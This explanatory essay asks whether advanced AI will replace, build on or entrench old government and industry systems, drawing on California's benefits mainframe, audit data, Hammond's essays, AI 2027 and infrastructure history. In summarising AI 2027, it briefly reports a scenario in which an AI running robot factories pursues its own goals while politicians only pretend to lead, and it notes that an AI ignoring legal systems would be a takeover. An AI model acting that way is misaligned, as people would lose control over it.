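# Advanced AI Built on Flawed Institutions and Infrastructure

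## What counts as old infrastructure, and what is in dispute

Governments, banks, hospitals and utilities run on software, records and rules that earlier generations put in place, some of them before the internet existed. Many people who forecast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume it will replace this old infrastructure. Others expect AI to run on top of it and take on its faults. The disagreement matters for safety as well as economics, because AI systems act in the world through the computers, databases and offices that are already there.

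### A benefit claim in California

In the summer of 2020, a Californian who had lost a job could apply for unemployment benefit on a phone, through a website less than ten years old. Over 80% of new claimants started there. The official record of each claim was in a database on an IBM mainframe, a type of large central computer that governments and banks took up decades ago. A strike team that the state sent in that summer traced the layers between the website and the database, which it guessed dated from the 1980s (California GovOps, *Strike Team Final Detailed Assessment and Recommendations*, 2020). Every night, thousands of scripts in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, processed millions of transactions on the database.

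Two more generations of software sat between the website and the mainframe. In the 1990s, desktop PCs replaced the mainframe terminals, and staff at the Employment Development Department (EDD), the agency that pays the benefit, began to write "macros", scripts that imitate a clerk's keystrokes on the mainframe's text screen. By 2020 the macros had grown into a proper software library running on a few dozen workstations. Outside COBOL, they were EDD's only way to automate a significant new task. The second generation was a web application for staff, introduced in 2013. It moved much of the claims work into a browser but still had to write each change back to the mainframe. Staff told the strike team that they thought a 10 to 20 minute wait for this step was normal. The team itself saw waits of several minutes.

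If a claim passed every check, the computers handled it without human help. The California State Auditor found that EDD could not automatically process nearly half of the claims that people submitted online between March and September 2020. A claim that failed a check went into one of some 150 work queues, to wait for an employee with the web application open on one monitor and the mainframe's green text on the other. A claim could fail because its address was too long for the database field. On August 29, 2020, a queue named "Truncate Address" held 6,142 items, and employees had to shorten the address in each one.

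This is infrastructure, which here means a shared system, technical or organisational, that other activities depend on and that people seldom notice until it fails. The mainframe is also a legacy system, an old one that stays in use because other things depend on it, though it is hard to understand, change or secure. IBM still sells and supports the platform, and the strike team thought the state probably ran recent hardware. But the database design and the code are old, and the difficulty comes from everything connected to them.

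The installed base is all the equipment, software, records, skills and habits already in place, and anything new must connect to it. In California it included the few employees who understood the macros. It also included each claims processor's private knowledge of which of several routes to use for a given task, which made new staff hard to train.

The macros also illustrate technical debt, the future work that quick or outdated design choices create. They were cheap and they worked, and the strike team admired them, advising EDD to buy more workstations for them and leave the design alone. But a macro can only do what a clerk could do on the old screen, so any new function still had to be added to the mainframe first. California GovOps described a general pattern in which each added layer depends on all the earlier ones and tends to be more fragile, while the oldest parts become harder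 and more expensive to modify because so much relies on them.

Six years later the mainframe is still in use. California has been trying to modernise these systems since at least 2003, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of Efforts to Modernize EDD's Benefit Systems* (2026). Most parts of the current programme are finished or nearly so, including document upload and real-time identity checks. Appropriations will total $931 million if the legislature approves the governor's latest request. Work to replace the mainframe database began only this year, and the state has moved its expected completion from 2029 to 2031. The state now plans to move the two other benefit programmes first, with unemployment insurance as an optional later step. Meanwhile, the new features connect to the mainframe through what the analysts call "informal and untested data bridges".

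The newest layer is a chatbot. In August, EDD (2026) reported that more than 99,000 customers had used it to look up their claims, including payment details. Such a chatbot only reads information, whereas an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps. An agent might correct the address, upload a missing document and reopen the claim. As long as the mainframe holds the official record, each of those actions would ultimately have to change its database. This is mechanically similar to what the macros have done since the 1990s, except that an agent decides what to do next instead of following a fixed script.

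### Three kinds of inherited flaw

People who complain about "old systems" often have quite different faults in mind, and AI would meet each of them in a different way.

Some flaws are in the data: records are wrong or missing. EDD's identity office used a scanner that could not pick up red, the colour in which California driver's licences show the date of birth and the licence number, so clerks copied those details onto the page by hand, and the strike team saw one number with a 1 and a 7 swapped. (EDD has since fixed the scanner.)

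In other cases the software is flawed because its code is insecure or nobody has documented how it works. The US Environmental Protection Agency runs a 51-year-old system with known security holes that it cannot close without modernising the system.

The remaining flaws are in institutions, whose rules and incentives can defeat their own purpose. British ministries limited staff numbers to save money, which made it easier to bring in contractors than to hire. But the average contractor in central government costs three times as much per year as a civil servant.

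In practice the three overlap. The slow link between EDD's web application and its mainframe was a software problem, but it lasted for institutional reasons. The people who ran the web application could not see how the mainframe was performing, the people who ran the mainframe had no measure of delays in the web application, and claims staff had mostly given up on the helpdesk. The strike team also found 730,023 open items labelled "Stop Payment Alert" in the queues. Experienced staff knew that these were leftover automatic notices they could safely ignore, but a newcomer, human or machine, could not have learned that from the database alone.

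The institutional layer is probably the hardest for an outsider to picture. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer who worked on the California crisis, described it to the US Senate in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (Pahlka, 2024). She found close to 10,000 pages of regulations governing unemployment insurance in the state, because legislators and agencies had added to them for almost 90 years and removed almost nothing. A claims processor who had been there for 17 years kept calling himself "the new guy". Pahlka also noted that in SNAP, the US food-aid programme, one in six eligibility decisions is substantively wrong, and 44% are wrong if procedural errors are included. The mistakes AI might make in such a programme have to be compared with that record.

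### How much of it there is

Nobody has a full inventory, and the best-known figures are softer than they look.

The British one comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). For DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), officials gathered the views of more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. From the survey they estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26% the year before. The 28% is an average of what organisations said about themselves, and the answers ran from 10% to 60%. About 15% of respondents could not offer even an estimate. (The review contains another 26%, which is easy to confuse with the earlier share: in a separate annual assessment, the number of legacy systems had grown by 26% since 2023. Assessors rated 22% of them "red", meaning that failure is both likely and damaging.)

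These numbers also depend on how legacy is defined. The 2025 review counted systems that were out of support, impossible to update, no longer cost-effective or too risky, and DSIT remarked that most private firms would use a wider definition and find more. Future British counts will use the UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, which since August 2026 has defined the term by persistent and unacceptable burden or risk, and explicitly not by age. A system is legacy if it crosses the threshold on any one of seven criteria, which include lapsed contracts, missing skills, weak security and reliance on another legacy system. A new chatbot that relies on a legacy mainframe could therefore count as legacy from launch.

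In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked instead for the worst cases. For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 agencies to name the three legacy systems most in need of modernisation. They scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, such as age, vendor support, programming language, security risk and running cost, and published the 11 with the highest scores. Those 11 were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. The oldest belongs to the Department of Defense, which had no plan to modernise it. Because the agencies chose the candidates, the list shows how bad the worst systems are but can't be used to estimate what share of federal systems are in a similar state.

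Costs are even harder to pin down. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, a figure that GAO's *IT Dashboard* repeated in October 2026, and agencies typically report that about 80% of it goes on running and maintaining existing systems. That share includes the upkeep of good modern systems, so it is not the cost of legacy systems alone, as writers sometimes suggest. According to DSIT, the British benefits ministry and NHS England are among the bodies that spend as much as 70–85% of their technology budgets on upkeep, compared with 67–70% in heavily regulated private industries and around 60% even among digital leaders. A better measure of the extra cost may be DSIT's estimate that a legacy system often costs three to four times as much to maintain as a modern equivalent, although the evidence it cites is one tax authority's contracts for COBOL systems.

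There is less evidence on data. OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* reports that, on average across member countries, only 63% of public institutions connect to their national system for exchanging data. In Britain, Public Finance's *Legacy systems and data issues undermining financial management* (2026) reported in June that the National Audit Office had warned that outdated systems and poor-quality data are holding back financial management across government. American auditors are still giving similar warnings. In November, Siefken and Fadel's *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026) reported that some federal computer systems date back to the moon landing.

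### Four positions and five questions of fact

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. As of December 2026, AI has not had an effect that large, but it is advancing quickly. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and it has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The owners of the systems in this section therefore drew up their modernisation plans with far less capable AI in mind than exists today.

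There are four broad views of what happens next. The replacement view is that AI will become good enough at designing and running new systems and organisations that people will abandon the old ones. The building-on view is that AI will connect to existing systems and institutions, as earlier technologies did, and depend on them for a long time. The repair view is that AI will read, rewrite and simplify old code and rules, removing their flaws without replacing them. The entrenchment view is that AI will make flawed institutions so much cheaper and easier to run that the pressure to reform them fades.

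People can hold more than one of these views at once. Pahlka hopes for repair and wants agencies to use AI to propose drastic simplifications of their rules. In the same testimony, she warns of entrenchment, saying that government may become too complex for any human to follow if agencies use AI merely to cope with the existing rules. Outcomes may also differ between institutions. For example, banks might replace their old systems while benefit agencies patch theirs.

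Much of the disagreement is about five questions of fact. The first is how quickly people have replaced old systems in the past, or bypassed them by building new ones alongside. Agencies had modernised three of the ten systems on GAO's 2019 list by February 2025, which looks slow, but the people doing that work mostly lacked the tools that exist now. The second is whether AI can rewrite old software faithfully, so that the new code does everything users rely on, including what nobody wrote down. The hope of repair depends heavily on whether it can, and quick replacement would be much easier if so.

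The other three questions concern what happens while the old systems remain. One is how flaws in inherited data affect AI behaviour, including whether a capable model catches the swapped 1 and 7 or acts on them with confidence. Another is what happens when AI agents act through insecure and ageing systems, where even a well-behaved model may be working through a database that an attacker can alter. The last is what automated decisions do inside flawed institutions. Automation strengthens the case for repair if it exposes contradictory rules and gets more cases right, but it strengthens the case for entrenchment if it mostly lets an agency apply bad rules faster and to more people.

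## The case that advanced AI will replace existing institutions and systems

California's benefits mainframe has so far outlasted the plans to modernise it. People who expect AI to replace such systems can accept that history, because they mostly don't expect agencies to finish modernising. Some expect citizens and firms to drift to private alternatives, and others expect AI to build a new economy so quickly that the old one stops mattering.

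### Hammond's argument from transaction costs

The fullest argument about institutions is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. (Leviathan is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state.) Hammond starts with the economist Ronald Coase's question of why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from independent contractors. Coase's answer was transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that they deliver. When these costs are high, hiring and supervising people is cheaper than negotiating a contract for every task.

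Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. It would take far too many negotiations for a factory to reach a deal with everyone who breathes its smoke, so a government taxes the factory according to an estimate of the harm. The size and shape of an institution therefore depend on how hard it is to bargain, search and monitor. The second of the Foundation for American Innovation essays cites a historical test by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Using the fact that railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, they estimated that the bureaucracy grew when politicians could monitor distant officials more easily.

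The next step in the argument is that AI cuts these costs. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes the difficulty of bargaining as the chief justification for government intervention in disputes over anything from leaf blowers to factory emissions, and suggests that AI agents could remove that difficulty. Obadia (2026) goes further in a programme thesis for a British research agency, saying that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs.

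Institutions fitted to the old costs would then run into trouble. Some would lose their purpose. Hammond asks whether the US will need a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration if every car drives itself and nobody dies on the road. Others would have more work than they could handle. *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023) warned Congress that AI lawyers could overwhelm the courts and that AI agents could file more freedom-of-information requests than agencies can answer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves around 50 new drug molecules in a typical year, and Hammond doubts that it could cope with 500 or 5,000. In these examples, people are doing ordinary, legal things in much larger numbers, not misusing AI.

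Governments can use AI too, and Hammond agrees that they should, but he expects private firms to adopt it faster and face fewer legal limits. For example, even if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the US Constitution would let a defendant refuse the test, while a private company might simply analyse a recording of someone's face. Hammond therefore expects government functions to move to private firms. As a small-scale example, he cites New York's taxis, whose share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in the five years after ride-hailing apps arrived.

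The weakest step is probably from "transaction costs will fall" to "existing governments will lose". Mastrorocco and Teso found that cheaper monitoring helped to build a bureaucracy, and Hammond concedes that AI could let regulators write much more detailed rules. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) is similarly ambiguous. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. Powerful AI could write down much of that knowledge and process far more of it, which would change where control works best. Falling transaction costs are a good reason to expect institutions to change a great deal, but the state may not end up smaller.

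The comparison with printing has the same limits. Hammond expects widely available AI to be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press". In his account, the English Civil War broke out just as the volume of printed material was rising sharply. Parliament's control of the press all but collapsed in 1643, and religious dissenters could suddenly find one another and organise against the Church. But the war came two centuries after the press was invented, Hammond himself says it had many other causes, and the long upheaval produced stronger and more centralised states. In a later interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, Hammond predicted that an AI transition would be similar in size but much faster.

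### Deep reform or collapse

Hammond told Congress that the US must "modernize government at the firmware-level, or risk ubiquitous system failure". Firmware is the software built into a device, beneath what the user sees. The equivalents in government are procurement rules and administrative procedures. Hammond thinks that adding AI to an outdated process would leave those rules and procedures unchanged.

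The third Foundation for American Innovation essay describes a future in which the US government barely changes. At first AI fits easily into existing processes, because it can do paperwork and compliance without the custom software that companies used to need. By the early 2030s regulators can no longer track the economy, and technical debt prevents them from catching up. Courts sort lawsuits by type to cope with the volume, and more commercial disputes go to private AI arbitrators. In the late 2030s the federal government hands more and more of its functions to contractors. After 2040 the country would be a failed state except for scattered jurisdictions that govern themselves, some of them well.

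Hammond warns against this outcome and against the opposite one, in which a frightened state uses AI to watch and control everyone. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, call the two dangers an "absent" and a "despotic" Leviathan. The forecast of collapse is conditional, because Hammond's reasoning would allow governments to survive in a different form if they reformed deeply enough.

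In Hammond's 2023 scenario, human-level AI arrived without an immediate leap to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. His emphasis has since changed. On November 2, 2026, he wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that now that AI might automate its own research, true superintelligence had gone from speculation to "an urgent question of national readiness".

### The argument from speed

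An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. If this happened, years of technical progress could fit into months, and a modernisation plan that ends in 2031 would be out of date long before then.

The best-known attempt to work this out in detail is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Limited computing power restricts the experiments they can run, but they still make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. By mid-2028 their successor is far better than the best humans in every field.

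Next, the US and China create special economic zones to speed up their military build-up. Governments waive the usual regulations in these zones, and an AI plans production. The AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories, and most of what the factories make goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots per month.

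Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics tend to expect AI and the economy to advance together over decades, with construction times and regulation slowing both. Alexander and his co-authors expect software to race ahead first, leaving a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. Special economic zones then look like a natural solution, since AIs can build on any spare land, even a desert. Alexander cites the precedent of Willow Run, the factory where Ford was making a bomber every hour three years after the US government's first request. In *AI 2027*, a similar conversion takes about one year, and Alexander says he is sceptical of this part.

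The zones bypass the old institutions but leave most of them in place, so Californians might still have to wait for the mainframe. New medicines in the scenario still go through the FDA, faster than ever before but very slowly compared with the AI's pace. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo told a journalist that if people kept AI under control, most lives could stay largely the same, with hyper-efficient robot factories nearby.

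AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has revised its dates twice this year. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events are moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

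It also contained a simple model that shows how such dates are calculated. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder when the speed-up reaches about 20. For that, the gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The forecasts assume that progress will be as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't allow for governments slowing it down.

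This track record supports the technical half of the argument better than the institutional half. The authors say their account of AI automating coding in early 2026 was very accurate, but their account of mid-2026 was "more of a miss", mainly because the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects. That was a prediction about how fast a government would reorganise an industry, and the zones depend on a similar prediction, that two governments would set aside their own rules within months.

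In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this delay but does not forecast it. Even with the delay, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group still expects AI to transform the economy, but its preferred path depends on today's governments negotiating a deal and verifying it.

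### The argument from new entrants

Old systems could also disappear without an intelligence explosion, if customers move to new firms that never used them. Peter Leyden, a technology writer, argues in Freethink's *What if you could start civilization over with AI?* that start-ups which build from scratch on a new technology "always win in the end". He cites Apple, which transformed personal computers although IBM dominated computing, and Google, which transformed search although Microsoft was on top when the internet arrived. Leyden thinks older companies are too entangled in what they already do, and that attempts to fit AI into legacy systems will fail or at best work poorly.

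"Always" is too strong. Google, which Leyden counts among the giants that OpenAI overtook, is again one of the leading AI developers. The IBM example is also awkward, because a newcomer can win the new market while the old system keeps running underneath. Desktop PCs replaced the terminals at California's benefits agency, but the claims stayed on an IBM mainframe.

Large firms need layers of managers partly because employees are hard to monitor. Hammond argues that AI agents don't slack off, so a company of three people could do work that used to take thousands. Established firms would be slow to copy this because of the "innovator's dilemma", in which organisations avoid new technology that would undercut their existing business. City taxi commissions, for example, could have built their own ride-hailing apps but generally didn't. Hammond imagines similar private rivals for settling commercial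 disputes and even approving drugs.

These cases differ in whether people are allowed to leave. Two companies can agree in a contract to take their disputes to a private arbitrator. A drug company can't choose a different regulator, because Congress wrote the approval process into law, which Hammond acknowledges is the real obstacle at the FDA. An unemployed Californian can't take a claim to a competing benefits agency either. Hammond observes that firms constantly form and fail, but there is only one federal government. It has on rare occasions remade itself, as under Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, but start-ups didn't bring about those changes.

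### Three claims that people run together

The replacement view often combines three claims that need different premises: that AI could replace the old systems, that competition would force it to, and that the result would be free of the old flaws.

AI could replace a system if it can do everything the old system did, including work that nobody wrote down, such as knowing which of EDD's automatic alerts staff could safely ignore. For physical systems, AI also needs robots or people to do the building. The argument from speed mostly supports the claim that AI could replace existing systems, and recent progress in AI has made that claim much more plausible.

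The claim about competition holds only if there is a rival, users can switch to it, and the law lets it operate. Replacing the old system must also be a quicker or cheaper way to win than attaching AI to it. The pressure could be intense between countries. Alexander compares economies growing at 25% and 50% a year, and calls a long delay in full automation "slow-motion national suicide". But a government in a hurry might equally connect AI to the systems it already has. The pressure also weakens if countries can agree to slow down, as in *AI 2040*.

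A new system will be free of the old flaws only if it doesn't inherit bad records, rules or incentives. Its builders must also avoid adding serious faults of their own. A new benefits system that imported EDD's old records would import their errors too, and it would have to apply the same regulations unless someone repealed them.

Leyden comes closest to this last claim, with the advice to think fresh and "get it right from the start". Hammond and *AI 2027* do not make it. Hammond counts it as an advantage that private providers don't have to respect people's rights the way governments do, so some old protections would disappear along with the old delays. In the *AI 2027* ending with the robot zones, the factories are new and efficient, but the AI running them pursues its own goals. Politicians stay in office and perform "a charade" of leading, which resembles what other writers call gradual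 disempowerment.

So someone can dismiss the dangers of running AI on flawed infrastructure only if all three claims are true and AI replaces the old systems before it does anything important through them.

### What AI would need at the start

The main objection to rapid replacement is that even a very capable AI would begin inside the existing economy. It would need electricity, a way to pay people, reliable suppliers and courts that recognise its owners' property. Alexander's account of automation begins with superintelligences asking for money, government support and factories, and the first factories might be existing car plants in Detroit with human workers. Ford moved quickly at Willow Run partly because it already knew how to build and staff factories. Leyden expects AI to spread faster than the internet did because it can use the computers, networks and digital records built over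 the past 40 years.

*AI 2027* argues that this dependence on the human economy would be real but brief. Trade with humans would matter a great deal at first, while the robot economy is young and there is plenty of existing equipment to use up. Later, the robots would make more of their own supplies and would need more than humans could provide. *AI 2027* estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year without outside trade, and faster with it.

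Suppose the robot economy starts at 1% of the size of the human economy, and the human economy stays the same size. The robot economy would catch up in six to seven years if it doubled every year, or in a little over three if it doubled every six months. Both are very fast by historical standards, but they leave several years in which power grids, ports and payment systems could slow the robot economy's growth or fail under the added demand.

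The reply is also more convincing for materials such as steel than for institutions such as property law. A robot economy can stop needing human-made parts, but its owners have a claim to it only as long as courts, registries and governments recognise that claim. In *AI 2027*, the early investors in the zones become trillionaires, and their wealth consists of entries in inherited legal and financial systems. An AI could stop relying on those systems by ignoring them, but for the humans involved that would be a takeover.

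Even a brief dependence could come at a bad time, because it would cover the years when people are deciding how much control to give advanced AI. Hammond ends the third essay with this worry, writing that the earlier stages of AI might not kill anyone but could wreck the institutions people will need when a more dangerous stage arrives.

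## The case that advanced AI will be built on existing systems

In *AI 2027*, the robot economy needs human suppliers and human courts for a few years and then mostly stops needing them. People who think advanced AI will be built on existing systems expect it to depend on them more heavily and for longer. Their evidence comes largely from historians and sociologists who have studied how railways, telephone networks, power grids and the internet grew. In those histories, a new system usually connects to older ones and takes on some of their faults.

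### Infrastructure grows on an installed base

One of the field's founding papers, *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), is about a failed project called the Worm Community System. The system was a digital library for about 1,400 biologists who studied *C. elegans*, a tiny transparent worm. Over three years, Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 sites. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on to it. Many labs used computers only for email, word processing and graphics, and the "computer person" was often a student. Meanwhile, some biologists had started using Mosaic, an early web browser, and other general internet tools.

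Star and Ruhleder argued that infrastructure is a relationship between a system and people's work, so the same object can be infrastructure for one person and not for another. For example, the water supply is infrastructure for a cook making dinner, but not for a plumber repairing the pipes.

"Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure" lists eight properties of infrastructure. It sits inside other structures and social arrangements. People can use it without setting it up again for each task. It reaches beyond one event or site. Members of a group take it for granted, while newcomers have to learn it. It both shapes and is shaped by people's habits (computer keyboards copied the QWERTY layout because typists had learned it). It follows standards, which let it connect to other systems. It grows on an installed base of existing systems. Its users usually notice it only when it breaks.

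For AI, the installed base probably matters most. Star and Ruhleder wrote that new infrastructure inherits both the strengths and the limitations of what is already there. For example, optical fibre runs along old railway lines, which gave the builders a continuous route but also limited the cables to where the trains had gone. Star and Ruhleder warned that designers who ignore such constraints may distort or kill their own project.

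New systems can displace old ones, as the Web did, but the Web ran on an internet that researchers had been building for two decades. *Report of a Workshop on “History & Theory of Infrastructure”* (Edwards, Jackson and colleagues, 2007) summarises the conclusions of more than thirty historians, social scientists and system developers. They found that major infrastructures typically took 40 to 50 years to spread, and that email, the Web and mobile phones grew explosively only because they could use older infrastructure that had spread more slowly.

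AI can spread very quickly while still depending on existing systems. Chatbots were able to reach many millions of people within weeks because those people already had phones, browsers and internet connections.

### How old systems gather momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes developed a more detailed account from the history of electric power. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that social pressures and constraints help decide how technology develops, so historians should study whole systems that include companies and laws as well as machines. Other inventors also had light bulbs, but Hughes told an interviewer in American Heritage's *We Get Technology We Deserve* that Thomas Edison planned the generators, cables and bulbs together, and habitually looked for the weakness in a system and concentrated on that.

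*Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) describes the phases, which can overlap, that Hughes thought large technical systems go through. Inventors develop a system, others carry it to new places, and it grows. Eventually it acquires momentum, along with a local style that reflects the surrounding geography, laws and culture.

Technological momentum is Hughes's term for the growing resistance of a large technical system to change as equipment, firms, skills and laws accumulate around it. A power grid has stations that can run for decades more, engineers who trained on them, banks that lent money for them and regulators who know how to set their prices. The engineers, banks and regulators all have something to lose if the system changes. Hughes thought it took a shock on the scale of a war to break this momentum. Other historians have since argued that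 new technology combined with social and regulatory movements can also break it.

Systems also lose momentum. Sovacool and colleagues added later phases to the model, in which mature systems reorganise, lose territory to challengers and decline, as American streetcars and British coal did. These phases make the theory more realistic but less useful for forecasting. Momentum has no unit of measurement, and historians can recognise it afterwards much more easily than they can predict when it will end.

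Hughes's other main concept is the reverse salient, the lagging part that holds back a whole technical system. In military use, the term means a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes 1991) gives the example of the ship's compass. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and both disturbed the magnetic compass. Guns were gaining range at the same time, so a small compass error now caused a wide miss. Navies had money to spend on the problem, and by the eve of the First World War the inventor Elmer Sperry and several others had introduced the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect.

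If AI improves quickly, old databases and approval procedures could also become reverse salients, the parts that hold back the rest of a system. People work hard to fix such parts, which weakens a simple version of the view that advanced AI will be built on existing systems. Edwards and colleagues note that several groups often reach a solution at around the same time. But they add that the most important reverse salients are often legal, political or cultural, and a better device may not help with those.

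London's early electricity supply was new technology with a flaw that came from much older institutions. According to Hughes, the city had 65 electrical utilities and 49 different types of supply system, and a Londoner might use several incompatible kinds of electricity in one day. British engineers were as good as their foreign rivals, but Parliament had passed laws that kept each supplier within local government boundaries, because local authorities wanted to be able to regulate it. Most of those boundaries originated with the medieval church.

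### Gateways

When incompatible systems compete, one occasionally wins outright. More often, according to Edwards and colleagues, someone builds a gateway, an adapter that lets the systems work together. Some gateways are improvised and link two particular systems. Others are standards, such as the shipping container, which can travel on any ship, train or lorry with the right fittings. National or global infrastructure has generally needed standards.

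Edwards and colleagues also found that gateways work best when they don't restrict how people do their jobs. Email spread widely because people could use it for almost any task. Software that required offices to work in one particular way mostly failed to become infrastructure.

Ole Hanseth, a Norwegian researcher on information systems, argues that nobody can design something like the internet as a whole, because it has no fixed set of users and no single owner. People extend it one connection at a time, and what is already installed limits what they can add. Hanseth calls this work cultivation, and Edwards and colleagues also prefer words like "growing" and "fostering" to "building".

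A capable AI model is an unusually flexible gateway. It can read a scanned form, an undocumented file or an old text screen, and pass on the contents in the format the next system needs. The macros at California's benefits agency were improvised gateways that specialists had to maintain. If AI can produce such connections on demand, organisations will have less need to agree on a common standard or replace the systems at either end.

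The ability to link old systems through custom connections is one of the better reasons to expect advanced AI to run on old infrastructure, but it is also a reason to worry about the result. Standard shipping containers have the same corner fittings everywhere, and thousands of companies have tested them, whereas thousands of custom connections could each fail in a different way. California's analysts were complaining about untested data bridges when people were still writing them. Even a gateway that works perfectly would deliver wrong records as efficiently as correct ones.

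### Lock-in, with numbers

AI looks likely to lower switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in moving from one system to another. These costs can cause lock-in, where users stay with a system although a better one exists. But lock-in can also happen without switching costs, when users would have to leave together.

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known model of how lock-in starts, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Each person has a natural favourite, but also values a technology more if more people already use it. Suppose you value your favourite at 80 and its rival at 50, and each existing user adds 0.1 to either. You will choose the rival once it leads by more than 300 users, because 300 × 0.1 makes up the difference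 of 30. When one technology is that far ahead, even people who naturally prefer the other one join it, and its lead can only grow. The chance order of early arrivals can therefore decide which technology wins, even if the other would have served everyone better.

The newcomers in Arthur's model choose once and never reconsider. Old infrastructure already has users who must decide whether to leave, but similar arithmetic applies. Suppose an old system is worth 50 + 0.1n to each of its users and a new one is worth 80 + 0.1n, where n is the number of people using that system. The fixed number is what the system is worth on its own, and 0.1n is what a user gains from being able to deal with its other users.

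All 1,000 users start on the old system, so each gets 50 + 100 = 150. Anyone who moves alone gets about 80. If everyone moved, each would get 80 + 100 = 180.

| What the others do | You stay | You move |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else moves | 150 | 80 |
| 350 others have moved | 115 | 115 |
| Everyone else has moved | 50 | 180 |
| Nobody else moves, but a gateway reaches 80% of the old network | 150 | 160 |

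Everyone would gain 30 by moving together, but nobody moves alone. The example already assumes that switching costs nothing, so AI that rewrote all the software for free would not by itself solve the coordination problem, and all 1,000 people would stay where they are.

Somebody with money or authority could start the switch by moving only the first third of users. Once about 350 people have moved, the new system benefits people more than the old one, and the rest will follow without persuasion. The US defence research agency ARPA did something like this in the late 1960s, when universities were reluctant to share their computers, which ARPA was paying for, over its new network, the forerunner of the internet. In an interview that Edwards and colleagues quote, Lawrence Roberts, who worked on the network at ARPA, recalled telling the universities that they would get no new computers until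 they had used up what the network offered.

If a gateway lets someone on the new system still reach a share g of the old network, being the first to move is worth 80 + 100g, which exceeds the 150 from staying once g is above 0.7. A gateway that reaches half the network would not be enough, because the first mover would get only 130. AI could make a large difference, since it might extend a gateway's coverage from half of the old system's formats and special cases to nearly all of them.

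The new system could also be good enough that people would switch even if no one else did. It would have to be worth more than 150 on its own, three times as much as the old one. Advocates of rapid replacement can reasonably reply that very advanced AI might deliver improvements that large, and the model doesn't rule this out.

This kind of lock-in applies to systems that are valuable because other people use them, such as payment networks and data formats. It applies less to a database with one owner. California's officials can retire the mainframe without getting a thousand separate users to agree, but they do have to move everything that depends on it. That is slow and expensive, but it is an ordinary switching cost, which AI might cut dramatically. I therefore expect cheap rewriting to help most inside single organisations and least with standards that many organisations share.

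Economists also disagree about how often lock-in has preserved a worse system. The usual examples are the QWERTY keyboard and VHS tapes. Critics reply that the supposed losses from adopting them are improbable, and that nobody can prove them because nobody knows how the rival technologies would have turned out if the whole world had adopted those instead.

### How writers apply this to AI

The most influential application to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that people can remain in control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor.

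"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that forecasters often merge. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products and applications. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use the technology. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require new laws, norms and company structures. A breakthrough in invention doesn't automatically speed up the other stages.

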